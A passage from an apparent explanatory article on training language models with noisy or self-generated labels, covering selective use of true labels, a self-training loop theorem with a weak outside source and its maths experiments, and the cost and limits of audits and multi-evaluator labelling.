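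Choosing which problems get true labels can reduce the number of labels needed. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used true labels for 20% of problems and majority-vote labels for the rest. Training collapsed when they picked the 20% at random but remained stable when they picked the problems where a true label would change the rewards most. Picking those problems requires knowing the answers in advance, so their practical method trains classifiers to predict which ones they are and discards the remaining doubtful problems. A sample chosen this way gives a biased estimate of the evaluator's average error because it overrepresents the worst mistakes. An unbiased estimate requires a separate random sample, or known selection probabilities to reweight the cases.

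### How little good data can suffice

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more optimistic result for a loop that trains a language model on a fixed set of prompts, with some help from an outside source that may be wrong most of the time.

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and a quality check looks for a correct one.
2. The prompts with no correct answer go to the outside source, which answers at least a share β of them correctly. Nobody checks these answers.
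3. The next model trains on all the data so far, including the new answers. The outside answers from each round have a fixed total weight α, however many there are.

For any β above zero, the share of prompts the model fails on can be made as small as desired. The theorem requires log(2/u)/β + 2α/(βu) + 1 rounds to bring that share down to u. With β = 0.1 and both α and u at 0.01, that is 74 rounds. With 7,000 prompts, the model must also write about 175 answers to each prompt in every round.

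The proof works because the set of unsolved prompts shrinks. Once the outside source gives a correct answer to a prompt, the next model has a reasonable chance of repeating it. The repeated answer then passes the quality check, and more correct copies enter the data in later rounds. The wrong outside answers have little total weight, and their effect keeps shrinking.

Most of the reliable information therefore comes from the quality check, which the theorem assumes never errs on the model's answers. If the check accepted a persuasive wrong answer, the loop would copy that answer in the same way and never send the prompt to the outside source. The theorem also assumes that the model can fit any dataset exactly, and that the outside source still answers a share β of the prompts correctly when only the hardest remain. The guarantee covers only the prompts used for training, and the prompts don't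 change in response to the model.

Amin and colleagues tested three versions of the loop on school maths problems, using a 2-billion-parameter model. After five rounds, accuracy on new problems had fallen from 21.9% to 15.3% without any checking. It rose to 37.1% when the model trained only on its own correct answers, and to 44.6% when it also received answers from a weak outside source. This source was the original model, allowed many attempts, and the researchers used known answers to control how many of its responses were correct. On programming problems, the outside answers made no clear difference to performance on new tasks.

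### Costs, and tasks without a true label

*Causal Judge Evaluation* puts the cost of a trusted label at about 16 times that of a score from a model judge. At that price, the coin's audit of 1,800 cases costs as much as 28,800 scores. Using true labels alone would take 3,200 cases, which cost as much as 51,200 scores. If the recorded labels already exist, the audit is cheaper, but not dramatically. There may be little room for improvement, since Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

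| Remedy | What the owner pays for | If nobody can establish the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | True labels for a sample, repeated if the error changes | Impossible |
| Error-rate correction | A calibration set, whose size grows as 1/J² | Impossible, unless the rates are known from elsewhere and still apply |
| Several evaluators | At least three labels per case | Possible, but nobody can check that errors are independent |
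| Mixing in true labels | True labels for a large share of all cases | Impossible |
| Amin and colleagues' loop | A reliable check, many generated answers and a weak outside source | Impossible |

An audit can't measure and subtract the evaluator's error if the auditor makes the same error. A panel of experts grading essays might have this problem, for example, because a confident tone may influence them as much as it influences the original evaluator.

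Dawid and Skene's method produces an answer without true labels, but the owner can't tell whether to believe it. In the example above, shared mistakes made three evaluators' votes look like those of independent evaluators with quite different accuracies. A fourth evaluator would give the owner more voting patterns to compare, but an error common to all four would still look like the truth. Drawing labels from predicted probabilities can keep the loop close to the evaluators' shared judgement, but it can't measure how far that judgement is from the target.
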